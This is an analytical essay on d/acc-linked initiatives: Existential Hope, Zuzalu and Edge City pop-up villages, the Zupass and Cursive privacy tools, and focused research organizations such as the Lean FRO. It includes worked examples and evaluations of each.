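Existential Hope has produced no good evidence that its work affects what engineers build. Listener numbers and course enrollments show interest, but people who sign up for a course on hopeful futures are likely to care about the subject already. Announcing the course on the Effective Altruism Forum on Foresight's behalf, elte conceded that it was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers who already worried about AI. It was meant to interest newcomers, especially those without a technical background, in AI governance and alignment, and it could do that without changing what engineers build.

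One historical case gives some support to the broader idea that fiction can influence scientists, although the story involved was a frightening one. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells in which countries destroy cities with atomic bombs. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later recalled that he kept his patent secret because the novel had shown him what the invention could lead to.

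Foresight's own history is a more hopeful example, though the result was mixed. Drexler's writing in the 1980s drew many people to nanotechnology and helped make it famous. His vision also attracted funding, but he couldn't control how the money was spent. When governments began to spend heavily on the field, most of the money went to new materials and chemistry, and little to the machines he had described.

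Buterin's scenario for 2042, with its pocket air testers and open vaccines, is also worldbuilding. It makes d/acc much easier to understand than a list of technologies would. But Buterin published it in 2025, three years after Balvi began funding such work, so it may have served mainly to explain the grants to other people.

Supporters of Existential Hope can reasonably reply that this sort of influence is slow and hard to measure. A student who takes the course at 19 might start a company at 30 without remembering what first interested them in the subject. The program is also cheap, so it would need to change only a few careers to be worthwhile. And people rarely learn what to build from warnings alone. Someone convinced that the next pandemic could be terrible still needs to know that air sensors are worth working on.

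Foresight could test part of this at little cost. It expected to accept only 9% of applicants to its 2024 fellowship and said that more deserved a place. In a similar year, it could choose the strongest candidates as usual, then fill the last ten places by lottery from 20 applicants it considers about equally good. Two years later, it could ask all 20 what they were working on. Ten fellows are too few to reveal a small effect, but Foresight could repeat the lottery every year and combine the results.

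## Zuzalu, Edge City and the d/acc conferences

Zuzalu was a temporary town of about 200 people at a resort in Montenegro, which Vitalik Buterin and a small team ran from March 25 to May 25, 2023. Buterin published his first d/acc essay six months after it ended. Around 20 groups held similar gatherings over the next year and a half, and d/acc had its own conference day in Bangkok in November 2024. The best-documented products of these gatherings are privacy tools, which people have mostly used at other gatherings.

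### Two months at a resort

Buterin had been reading about "network states", a term from a 2022 book by the investor Balaji Srinivasan. Srinivasan proposed that a community could form online around shared values, acquire property in many places and eventually gain recognition as a country. Buterin thought the discussion had stayed theoretical for too long. In a podcast from Zuzalu on the Charter Cities Institute's website, he called the gathering a "crazy social experiment" and said the idea was about six months old. The idea would therefore date from late 2022, a year before he published the name d/acc.

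Buterin's *Why I Built Zuzalu* (2023) explains Zuzalu's unusual length. Hacker houses, where programmers live and work together, can last for years but usually hold 10 or 20 people. Conferences hold thousands but end within a week. Buterin wanted a group large enough to have subcultures and a stay long enough to feel like ordinary life instead of a trip.

The extra time makes repeat meetings much more likely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Alice eats dinner with five people chosen at random each evening. At a four-day conference of 8,000 people, she has about a 2% chance of sitting with the same stranger twice. In a town of 200, over 61 evenings, she would sit with each of the other residents about 1.5 times on average (61 × 5 / 199). People don't choose their company at random, so she would see the ones she liked far more often.

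Four people began organizing Zuzalu in January 2023. They rented about a hundred apartments at once in the off-season, which made an expensive resort much cheaper. Buterin mentions subsidies for people with little money, but doesn't say who paid for them or how much they cost. At the budgeted $15 per person per day, breakfast alone would have cost $183,000 for 200 people over 61 days.

About a dozen people each invited others, and the team also shared an application form among Ethereum developers, longevity researchers and European rationalists, who are interested in clear reasoning and often in AI risk. No more than a third of the residents came from any one country. Roughly a third were already digital nomads, and few families with children stayed for more than a few days. Buterin admits that even the subsidized residents were "quite elite" in their social connections.

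Each week had a theme, such as longevity, synthetic biology, public goods or zero-knowledge cryptography. Residents arranged much of the rest of the programme. Anyone could book the meeting room through a web page, and the morning cold plunges and karaoke started spontaneously.

### How much Zuzalu had to do with d/acc

In October 2023, a month before the d/acc essay, Buterin described Zuzalu as a test of whether online communities could become physical ones. It wasn't a d/acc project at the time. The closest he came to discussing defense was citing Srinivasan's hope for a movement that would protect freedom in a dangerous world, and he thought Zuzalu did not yet seem to be achieving anything that lofty.

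The clearest link between Zuzalu and d/acc is Zupass, an identity tool that residents used. In the November essay Buterin praised it as an example of d/acc principles and wrote that it was incubated at Zuzalu. He may have refined the idea of d/acc during two months of conversation there with biologists, cryptographers and people worried about AI, but he doesn't claim this in either essay. His interest in airborne disease predated Zuzalu, since he had set up Balvi in early 2022.

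Vitalik Buterin later connected Zuzalu with d/acc himself, in his essay *Let a thousand societies bloom* (December 17, 2025). He rejects three ways of changing a culture: imposing it from above, preserving it unchanged, and leaving it to individual choice. He compares this to the argument for d/acc, which also rejects three simpler positions. He wrote the essay more than two years after Zuzalu, so it isn't evidence of what anyone intended in 2023.

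### From Istanbul to Chiang Mai

The first successor, ZuConnect, ran in Istanbul from October 29 to November 11, 2023. Gitcoin's *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026) reports about 300 full-time residents and over 100 part-time visitors. Buterin then encouraged others to start their own versions without asking a central organization. According to Coinlive, he backed this with two quadratic funding rounds on Gitcoin totaling 500 ether, worth roughly $1.1 million at December 2023 prices.

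One applicant to the funding round wanted to pay a coordinator to find venues for a group of pop-up cities in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Such a group did appear there in October 2024, though it is unclear how much the round contributed. Edge City Lanna, ShanhaiWoo, The Mu, MegaZu and several others ran at about the same time. Residents could attend events at any of the pop-up cities, and representatives met every week. Many residents went on to the Devcon conference in Bangkok.

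Buterin calls this the most sustainable approach he has found, because each organizer has to attract only 30 to 300 people. Visitors still get the variety of a larger town. Coinlive's article was also enthusiastic, but its writer worked for IOSG Ventures, which sponsored The Mu.

Vitalia, a village for people interested in longevity, opened in February 2024 in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with many of its own laws. It later split in two. Buterin treats splitting as a reasonable way to govern a short gathering, because unhappy members can leave and organize another.

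### Edge City

Edge City is the largest organization to come out of Zuzalu. Janine Leger and Timour Kosters founded it in 2024. Leger had helped build Zuzalu and ZuConnect, and Kosters had spent a decade starting and investing in companies. A directory profile, *Edge City*, lists seven villages and over 11,000 participants by 2025.

Impala's *Edge Institute Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filing, lists more than 9,000 participants for 2024 alone, across three villages, including Crecimiento in Argentina, which Edge City only helped to start. If that figure and the overall headcount are both roughly right, the four later villages drew about 500 people each. The 2024 figure probably includes many people who came for only a day or two.

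Edge Esmeralda, a village held in Healdsburg, California, in June 2024, had about 1,300 participants, but only around 200 stayed the whole month. They slept in hotels and rented homes around the town, worked in shared offices and met for dinner at local restaurants. About 80 were children. Kosters reports in *Case Study* that participants organized over 93% of the sessions, including a day-long workshop on a brain imaging technique. Two participants built a solar-powered pavilion in nearby woods.

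Kosters writes that tickets and partnerships cover the costs. Buterin has heard that Edge City takes in more cash than it spends, but neither gives a budget. The summary of the tax filing lists $933,200 beside the villages without labeling it as income or spending. Either way, it is only about $104 per participant, so most people presumably paid for their own lodging.

Edge City also raises money for particular projects. Timour Kosters thanked the Ethereum network Optimism for supporting an art program at the villages. In 2024 Edge City gave grants and other help to more than 150 builders and scholars in fields including cryptography, biotechnology and AI safety. This support is the part of its work closest to d/acc, and a list of the recipients and what they did next would be more informative than the attendance figures.

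Devon Zuegel organized Edge Esmeralda with Edge City. *On the edge of Esmeralda* (Zuegel, 2024) describes the village as a prototype for a permanent town nearby. With a prototype, a planner can find out in a month whether residents walk to a shared dinner, instead of waiting years for the town to be built.

*Edge Esmeralda 2025* (Sculti, Kosters and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's second year in Healdsburg, with villages in Bhutan and Argentina to follow. A third Edge Esmeralda was due to run from May 30 to June 27, 2026.

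### A day for d/acc in Bangkok

The Ethereum Foundation hosted D/acc Discovery Day at Devcon, the conference it runs, on November 14, 2024. The foundation's *Six weeks until Devcon SEA in Bangkok* (2024) names Buterin and Vincent Weisser among the event's leaders, while Devcon's page credits a "D/ACC Community". Anyone with an ordinary Devcon ticket could attend, and almost 8,000 people had one by the start of October.

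Buterin opened with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). Other speakers covered biosafety (Devcon, *Visions of a Viable d/acc Biosafety Strategy*) and brain technology (Devcon, *Neurotech*, 2024). For the last half hour, Buterin joined the economist Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, whom he had thanked in his first d/acc essay, for the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). The d/acc and Edge City circles overlapped, since Dourado had also helped lead a weekend on robotics, aerospace and energy at Edge Esmeralda that June.

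A ten-minute talk can introduce programmers to far-UVC but is unlikely to start a project, and no company or research team is known to have begun at the event. The event is better evidence that d/acc has reached people in Ethereum than that it has led to new defensive work.

Later events that use the name have varied in size. BlueDot's def/acc hackathon in London drew dozens of people. Zuitzerland, a group that wants a permanent base in Switzerland, advertised a "d/acc accelerator" in Rome, apparently in autumn 2025. The event was a one-hour discussion about crypto villages, and its page showed nine people going.

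### Zupass

Zupass is a phone app that stores tickets and other credentials and lets people prove something about them without revealing the rest. 0xPARC, a foundation that supports applied cryptography, built it. Residents of Zuzalu used it to enter buildings and vote in anonymous polls.

Suppose Bob wants to ask the residents whether to turn a balcony into a gym. He needs to know that each voter lives there and votes only once, but not who they are. Alice's phone holds a secret number, and the organizers have a list of codes made from all the residents' secrets. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that her secret matches one of the codes, without showing which. It also computes a tag,

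tag = H(secret, poll),

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Alice votes again, her phone produces the same tag and the poll rejects her second vote. In another poll her tag is different, so Bob can't connect her two answers. The method can't hide everything. If only three people vote and all three vote yes, everyone who knows they voted also knows how.

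The work behind Zupass began before Zuzalu, although Liu (2024), in *Behind Zupass*, dates the project's "inception" to the event. According to 0xPARC's *DIP regarding PCD-based Ticketing for Devconnect*, the foundation had experimented with this sort of cryptography for years, and in early 2023 it saw an internal need for a framework to connect its apps. It might well have built one without Buterin's Zuzalu experiment.

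Zuzalu gave Zupass's developers about 200 people who used the unfinished software every day and complained about it in person. This helped because ordinary users often delete a bad app after one try. Buterin remembers Zupass as clunky at first and noticeably better by the end. Zupass began at Zuzalu as a product in daily use, but the line of research behind it did not begin there.

Nearly 10,000 people had used Zupass by early 2024, according to the team's application for a Gitcoin funding round. Most of the growth came from Devconnect, a large Ethereum event in Istanbul, where Zupass handled tickets and a game about collecting cryptographic frogs. 0xPARC was paying three full-time developers. At the d/acc day in November 2024, the engineer Rob Knight gave a ten-minute talk, *Zupass, identity and credentials beyond proof of personhood* (Knight, 2024). Zupass was more than a year old by then,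 so the event only showcased it.

### Cursive and encrypted matching

The engineers who later formed Cursive worked together at Zuzalu during its last two weeks. Cursive's retrospective describes 34 digital stamps that residents could collect by tapping their phones on chips in plastic cards. One was for attending a town hall and another was for meeting a rescued animal called Zuzu. The stamps went into Zupass, which kept each person's collection private even from its own server.

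In the Gitcoin funding application *NFC + ZK for communities to privately digitize in-person attestations*, the team says it began this work at the first Zuzalu and won the hackathon there. ZK Podcast says the same engineers' live experiments began only in late 2023, perhaps because the earlier stamps were simpler than what followed.

Cursive is better known for matching people's interests under encryption. Vivek, Andrew and Rachel (2024), in *Backpocket, MPC for human connection with NFC social graphs*, date that work to September 2023, four months after Zuzalu closed.

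In a simple version, Alice and Bob each go through the same list of interests and mark a 1 or a 0 beside each. Their phones encrypt the marks and multiply them while they are still encrypted. The two phones then have to cooperate to decrypt the products

xᵢ × yᵢ,

where xᵢ is Alice's mark for interest i and yᵢ is Bob's. A product is 1 only if both marked a 1. If Alice marks air filters and job hunting, and Bob marks air filters and karaoke, they learn that they share an interest in air filters. Bob doesn't find out that Alice wants to leave her job.

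The system can't stop people from lying. If Alice marks a 1 beside everything, the products equal Bob's list, so she learns all of it. A designer could limit the number of marks or show only a few matches, but then honest users would miss some matches.

The Cursive team began at Zuzalu, but its best-known technology was tested and shown only at later gatherings. About 500 people had access to the matching tool at zkSummit11, a cryptography conference in 2024. Cursive planned to test a new version at Edge City Lanna before taking it to Devcon. TACEO, a company that worked on the Devcon demonstration, describes visitors tapping one another's stickers to climb a leaderboard and win prizes.

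Cursive's biggest event was ETHDenver in 2024, where it gave out 12,000 chips. Attendees made 50,000 taps, or about four per chip, and completed 3,000 tasks that used zero-knowledge proofs. These are good numbers for a technical demonstration, but they don't show that anyone needed the privacy protection. The same methods could have more important uses, such as letting two hospitals find patients they have in common without exchanging their records.

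### Other products, and where they began

Buterin noticed that hardly anyone at Zuzalu paid for everyday things with cryptocurrency. According to Gitcoin's history, this problem inspired Daimo, an app for splitting bills and sending digital dollars. Daimo's developer, DC Posch, later joined Edge City's founders for a Devcon workshop, *Building Pop-up Villages that Accelerate Real World Crypto Adoption* (Kosters, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

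RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that designs new economic and voting systems, designed an experiment to test a community currency at Edge City's villages. Its own assessment, *Plural Money for Edge City*, reports that the first pilot showed the concept was viable and that the second made the currency more useful.

| Project | What existed before | What began at a gathering | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
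| Zupass | Years of related work at 0xPARC | First regular users, at Zuzalu | Tickets at large Ethereum events, talk at the d/acc day |
| Stamps by the future Cursive team | Zupass, which stored them | The stamps and the team's first event, at Zuzalu | 12,000 chips at ETHDenver |
| Cursive's encrypted matching | The team's work with chips | No known part | Use at zkSummit11, planned test at Edge City Lanna |
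| Daimo | No known earlier version | The problem it addresses, at Zuzalu | Payments app |
| Plural Money | RadicalxChange's concept | First pilot, at Edge Esmeralda | Second pilot, at Edge City Lanna |

None of these protects against pandemics. Zupass and Cursive count as cyber defense in Buterin's scheme, but most of their early users were at Ethereum events. Edge City's *EdgeOS Info Page* says that Zupass, Cursive and others all had trouble building for pop-up villages and connecting to their systems. Edge City was raising money to build a shared platform, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but it had also worked with both teams.

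### Who comes, who stays and what is left

Buterin makes several of the standard criticisms himself. Short rentals cost more than long ones, and he writes that Edge City "is not cheap to attend". Subsidies help with the price but do less for people who can't take a month off work or don't know anyone likely to invite them.

In a forum discussion of *Let a thousand societies bloom*, a commenter called arjie raised a related objection. Arjie likes these communities but has yet to see one attract a "first follower", a person from outside the founding culture who finds a reason to join. Arjie thinks Esmeralda selects for people who would happily attend a talk on crypto or urbanism every evening. Families and grandparents did come to Healdsburg in 2024, which partly answers the objection, though many may have been relatives of such people.

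Local ties are hard to form because a small country has few specialists. Montenegro has a little over 600,000 people, so if one person in 100,000 works on zero-knowledge proofs, the country has about six. Buterin recommends contacting people from the country who live abroad, and returning to the same place for years. He adds that renting rooms and buying food in the off-season is a useful contribution in itself, which is fair, though ordinary tourists could contribute the same way.

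Edge City has followed the advice about returning by going back to Healdsburg. Residents there led history tours and art classes, and two city managers gave a talk on running a town. Kosters describes the relationship warmly, but his article also promotes the next village with a discount code, so it would help to know what the town's other residents thought.

Sessions can also take time away from work. Kosters found that when everyone runs a session, the calendar becomes overwhelming. Buterin suggests "a college at 25% intensity", with agreed hours when nothing is scheduled. Someone who attends three hours of sessions every day in a four-week village spends 84 hours in them, about two working weeks.

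Buterin's most serious worry is that pop-ups are getting shorter and more alike, and will end up as ordinary conferences. He repeated it in January 2026 on Green Pill's *Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin*. Organizers have a financial reason to shorten their events, since one week is easier to sell than two months to people with jobs or children.

Srinivasan is more optimistic. *Popups are the new startups* (Srinivasan, 2025) compares a pop-up to a young company, which starts small and may grow very large. But most startups fail, and investors can see early whether customers are paying, whereas a pop-up can sell every ticket and still produce nothing lasting beyond a group chat among attendees. Srinivasan also runs Network School, a long-term community, so he has a stake in the comparison.

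### Buterin's case for hubs and zones

In the December 2025 essay, Buterin wants some of these communities to set up permanent hubs, which could have a farm, a healthy restaurant or computers with open hardware. ShanhaiWoo, which he admires for creating its own atmosphere, had only 40 days in one place and often had to use paper and cardboard. Hubs already exist in Chiang Mai and elsewhere, and ZuZone's *Devcon 8 Community Hub Proposal* would bring their founders together to share their experiences. Buterin still fears that the hubs will turn into glorified coworking spaces.

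A hub inside a city can be tiny because its residents use the city's shops and hospitals, but one outside a city needs more people. Próspera had about 100 residents when Buterin visited, and he found nothing within walking distance except one restaurant. He prefers the size of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town where 2,600 people support a school, a hospital and around ten restaurants.

Zones, unlike communities, change the law. Buterin expects countries to allow more of them, because a host government keeps its sovereignty and can share in the income. He also expects most zones and communities to remain separate organizations, because writing a legal code and building a community take different skills.

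He would like a zone to try a legal idea he credits partly to Hanson, which would let anyone do something risky as long as an insurer agreed to cover the harm. This would affect who pays for defense. Suppose a laboratory owns $5 million in assets and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs other people $1 billion. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the laboratory's own expected loss is only $500, because it can't lose more than it owns. Better air filtration that halves the risk for $20,000 a year would save it $250, so the laboratory has no financial reason to buy it. If an insurer had to cover the full $1 billion, the premium would be at least $100,000 a year, and halving the risk would cut it by about $50,000, more than the filtration costs.

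The difficulty is finding an insurer that can pay $1 billion and enough competing insurers to keep prices fair. Próspera is trying the idea with a single insurer, which the zone itself runs.

Critics call such zones havens for billionaires, or a new form of colonialism. Buterin answers that a powerful person with a radical idea does least damage by trying it "in a corner somewhere" with volunteers, and that he would much rather see this than an attempt to take over a government. He also says that people who begin working on zones lose interest in taking over countries. This may be true of the people he knows, but people who choose to work on zones may never have wanted to take over a country.

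His answer is convincing for voting systems and building codes, where a mistake would mostly harm the residents. It is weaker for biology. If a zone's lenient rules attract laboratories and a virus escapes from one, the infection won't stay inside the zone. A supporter of d/acc should want strict rules for research on viruses, even in a zone that otherwise has few rules.

Próspera also shows that local consent can be fragile. It pays 12% of its tax revenue to Honduras and has rules against expropriating anyone's land, and Buterin met Hondurans in its leadership. But in 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law that allowed such zones, and in 2024 the supreme court ruled against it. Buterin wants governments to have milder ways to pressure zones than abolishing them, and wants zones to ask the people around them what they need before a backlash starts.

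### Testing whether a gathering incubates anything

According to Gitcoin's history, people "conceptualized, built, or scaled" hundreds of projects, companies and other ventures at Zuzalu and its successors in the first year. "Conceptualized" could include ideas that people only talked about. Energetic people also start projects wherever they are. If one in ten of Zuzalu's residents would have started one in an ordinary year, the group would have produced 20 without going to Montenegro.

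A fair test would require asking applicants, before they arrive, what they are working on and with whom. Their answers would have shown how much of Zupass existed before Zuzalu. They would also prevent anyone from counting a two-year-old project as new because its founders gave a talk.

Organizers could assign some of the subsidized places by lottery, as Foresight could to test its fellowship, and then compare residents with similar people who stayed at home. If 10% of the losers and 20% of the winners went on to start a defensive project, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several villages would have to take part.

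The count should include the cost of people's time. Two hundred residents staying for two months have about 33 years of working time between them. If they got three quarters of their usual work done, they gave up a little over eight years of work. At $100,000 a year, that is worth more than $800,000, not including rent and flights. A few good teams could justify that cost, but a grant of the same size would pay for eight engineers for a year.

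Finally, an evaluator who doesn't know which applicants attended a pop-up city should judge what each project achieved among people who have never been to one. A cheap virus sensor that schools buy would score well, even if its inventors met socially at a pop-up city, while a new ticketing system for the next village would score poorly.

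## Focused research organizations

Convergent Research, an American nonprofit, lists ten focused research organizations (FROs) that it has launched. Each has a limited term to build one thing that other researchers need and give it away. One of them, the Lean FRO, maintains software for checking proofs, including proofs that a program is free of certain security flaws. None of the ten works mainly on pandemics.

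### One product and an end date

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organizations (FROs) in a 2020 policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent the next year to put the idea into practice. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, which they and colleagues published in Nature in 2022, says a FRO would have scientists, engineers and executives on staff and $20 million to $100 million to last around five years. It would commit in advance to milestones, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system.

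The founders' later figures are lower. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in autumn 2025, describes organizations with 10 to 30 employees and budgets of $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. A team of 20 with $35 million for five years would have $350,000 per person per year for salaries, equipment and all other expenses.

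Their model of success is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and scientists found many unplanned uses for sequencing. For example, health officials can now look for viruses in sewage.

Suppose Alice, a biologist, wants to build an instrument that tests a drop of blood for past exposure to 1,000 viruses, at a hundredth of today's cost. She needs optical engineers, programmers and someone who can manage suppliers. At a university she would mostly have doctoral students, who need papers of their own and leave when they graduate. An ordinary grant might pay for part of the work for three years, and she would have to state a hypothesis in the application even though her project is to build a machine. A startup could hire the engineers, but like a clean-air company, it would be under pressure to keep its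 design secret. A FRO can hire the same people, put one person in charge and publish the design.

Marblestone and Rodriques don't want most science to be done by FROs. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone suggests that a project probably isn't a FRO if an existing institution could do it with more money. By that test, a large trial of far-UVC in nursing homes doesn't qualify, because universities already know how to run trials, but developing an open design for a cheap airborne virus sensor might, because chemists, engineers and manufacturers would have to work on the same device for years.

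Convergent finds the ideas, recruits founders, helps raise the money and sits on each FRO's board. Scientists rarely write down plans that nobody would fund, so Convergent's staff interview them field by field. Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu call such unspoken plans "intellectual dark matter". Convergent's own founders estimate that 100 to 200 problems currently suit a FRO. Funding a FRO for every one of them, at $20 million to $50 million each, would cost $2 billion to $10 billion.

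### Proving that a program can't leak

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013. It is a programming language and a proof assistant, so a user can write a program and prove facts about it in the same language. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

Such a proof can prevent flaws like Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014 in software protecting much of the web. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which sometimes included passwords.

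Suppose the message has *n* characters, in positions 0 to *n* − 1, and the sender asks for *k* of them. The server reads positions 0 to *k* − 1. To show that this is safe, a programmer has to prove that for every position *i*,

if i < k, then i < n.

In the faulty program, nothing connects *k* to *n*, so no proof exists. If *n* is 5 and *k* is 500, position 5 is outside the message. Once the programmer adds a check that rejects any request with *k* greater than *n*, the proof takes one line: *i* < *k* and *k* ≤ *n*, so *i* < *n*.

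Testing can't give the same assurance as the proof, which covers every combination of *n* and *k*. If both are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. If every memory read in a program has such a proof, the program has no flaw of this kind, though it could still have others, such as a rule that lets the wrong employee open a file.

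Large companies already use Lean in this way. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a proof by Jonathan Protzenko of Google that one memory read in an image decoder always stays within bounds. Microsoft has rewritten parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean so that engineers can prove it correct. Amazon uses Lean for Cedar, a language for stating who may access what. Its engineers proved security properties of a simplified model about a tenth the size of the real program, and they run around 100 million random tests every night to look for differences between the model and the program. The assurance for the real program therefore rests partly on testing. Buterin's own community benefits from Lean too. The Ethereum Foundation supports ArkLib, a set of Lean libraries for verifying the kind of zero-knowledge proofs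 that Zupass relies on.

Proofs like these favor defenders, because a software company can prove its own code safe and fix whatever it can't prove, while an attacker gains little from learning that a program has no flaw. But Lean also helps make AI more capable. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of Amazon say formal proofs in Lean played a key role in training models that now solve research problems. A donor who fears rapid progress in AI would have to weigh that against the gains in security.

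### Who pays for Lean, and what they got

For several years Sebastian Ullrich, who began as a visiting master's student, was the only person besides de Moura contributing code to Lean. Convergent approached the two of them in autumn 2021, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), and they launched the FRO in July 2023. Its five-year mission was to make Lean self-sustaining (Lean FRO, 2023).

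| Donor | When | Gift to the Lean FRO |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation International | 2023 | $5 million |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin | 2023 | Amounts not stated |
| Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets | July 2025 | $5 million |
| Harmonic, an AI startup that builds on Lean | February 2026 | Amount not stated |
| Amazon | July 2026 | Amount not stated, but the largest in the FRO's history |
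| XTX Markets | By October 2026 | Amount not stated |

Gerko also gave $5 million to a separate initiative for Mathlib, the library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. If Amazon's gift was the biggest, it must have been larger than $5 million, so the FRO has raised more than $15 million. The FRO had 20 engineers in May 2026. If each costs $250,000 a year, they would cost $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, toward the low end of Convergent's range.

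Lean FRO publishes its goals in advance, so outsiders can check whether it meets them. In its second year, it planned to remove technical obstacles so that Mathlib could grow to 10 million lines, from 1.56 million in June 2024. By May 2026, Mathlib had reached 2.2 million lines and the FRO had issued 29 releases of Lean. The current plan covers only six months, from September 2026 to February 2027, because the FRO thinks the field is moving too fast for yearly plans. It includes three AI projects, one of which is a registry of verified results. These projects may well be useful, but they make the organization less focused.

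De Moura told the Simons Foundation that once people expected a reliable product, Lean would have been "impossible to run" without the donations. He is not a neutral source, but two people could not have supported a quarter of a million installations. Other donors included the cryptocurrency billionaire Charles Hoskinson, who gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million in 2021 for a center devoted to Lean.

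### A false proof, then a very long one

All of this depends on Lean's kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was false. It exploited a mistake in the kernel, which Kiran Gopinathan reduced three days later to a short proof of a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything, including that an insecure program is secure. According to the FRO's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, its developers issued a fix one hour after the report.

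Patrick Hulin had used an AI model to find another such mistake in the kernel that same month, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026). The FRO promised to invest in independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs. By October it had released one called con-leche. Its developers have proved that con-leche can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory has no contradictions.

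The new checker soon had an important test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take almost 24 years to read at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

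The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof itself. Another, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

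The FRO paid for engineers who made Lean work at that scale and who had repaired the kernel four months earlier. It didn't find the proof, and volunteers did much of the checking. The theorem has no direct defensive use, but a hospital could use the same procedure to accept a very long program from an AI system it doesn't trust. Someone would first have to state correctly what the program must do, which can be harder for hospital software than for a theorem.

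### Looking for a biological case

*These 'focused research organizations' are taking on gaps in scientific discovery* reported that Convergent had planned FROs to develop new antibiotics or generate data for preventing disease. Convergent's ten current FROs cover fields including brain mapping, astronomy and ocean carbon dioxide removal, but none works on antibiotics or outbreak detection.

The closest is Imprint, which studies immune memory to find hidden causes of chronic disease. After an infection, some immune cells survive for years with receptors that fit the germ, so a person's blood holds a partial record of past infections, including ones the person never noticed. In 2022, researchers who tested stored blood from American soldiers found that the risk of multiple sclerosis rose 32-fold after infection with the common Epstein-Barr virus. They already suspected that virus, but someone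 who could read the whole record cheaply could look for links without first suspecting a particular germ.

Such a search requires many samples. Suppose researchers compare patients with healthy people on 10,000 fragments of virus, none of them related to the disease. If each comparison has a 1% chance of suggesting a link by luck, they will find about 100 false links. Repeating the work with a second group of patients would cut the number to about one. Few university laboratories can process two groups of that size, so this is a plausible job for a FRO.

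Imprint belongs mostly on the "thrive" side of Buterin's scheme because its main work is on chronic disease. Its methods could also help researchers explain Long Covid or find out how many people have already been exposed to a new virus.

EvE Bio, another of the ten, is mapping which existing drugs act on which targets, and Marblestone describes its map as the largest of its kind. The map could matter in an outbreak, when doctors have to start with the drugs they already have. In February 2020 researchers used such information to suggest an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for Covid, and trials later found that it saved lives. Cultivarium, which makes unfamiliar microbes easier to grow and study, is harder to classify because better tools for putting DNA into microbes could help an attacker as well as a vaccine designer.

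### ARIA's two British organizations

The British research agency ARIA has paid Convergent Research to find FROs for the UK. Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* offered founders a six-month residency and a chance to pitch for full funding. Proposals had to fit fields that ARIA already supports, such as mathematics for safe AI and programmable plants. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five took part.

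In April 2026 Convergent Research (2026) and ARIA announced two new organizations. Meridial will map connections in living brains, and Echo Labs will work on "ecological intelligence". Neither is mainly about pathogens. One of the five teams had been planning hardware for governing AI systems, but it was not one of the two announced. Its idea was similar to the chips Buterin proposed, which stop working without regular approval.

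BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) puts ARIA's funding for both organizations at £21 million. That averages £10.5 million each (roughly $14 million), which is less than the minimum in Convergent's description of a FRO. The two may need other donors, or they may cost less.

In Issues in Science and Technology, Convergent's founders wrote that they were investigating FROs for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the control of AI systems. A donor like Buterin could also start one directly. The $190 million that CryptoRelief sent or promised to his research projects would have paid for three FROs at $50 million each, or nine at $20 million. He would have had to give up many of Balvi's smaller grants, and a FRO that took a year to recruit its team would have been of little use in early 2022.

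### Defensive groups that only look like FROs

PopVax is a company rather than a focused research organization because it has shareholders and no end date, although it began with one product and plans to give it away. The Airborne Institute in San Diego received a large donation and works for the public, but it isn't a focused research organization either, because it studies a whole field and is meant to last.

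RaDVaC gives away all its designs, as a FRO would, but its two known grants total only $2.6 million, enough to employ seven people for about a year at $350,000 per person. FutureHouse, a research laboratory that Rodriques co-founded, has the money and staff of a FRO, but Rodriques describes it as a bit different from a typical one.

The label matters to donors because a FRO promises to deliver something specific by a set date. Someone who funds a FRO for a virus sensor can ask in year five whether the sensor exists and who is using it, whereas a donor to a clean air institute has no comparable deadline.

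### What happens in year six

A time limit keeps a team from inventing new work just to stay employed. But the people who understand the product best may leave as others come to depend on it. If the Collatz mistake had surfaced a year after Lean's developers had left, repairing it would probably have taken much longer than an hour.

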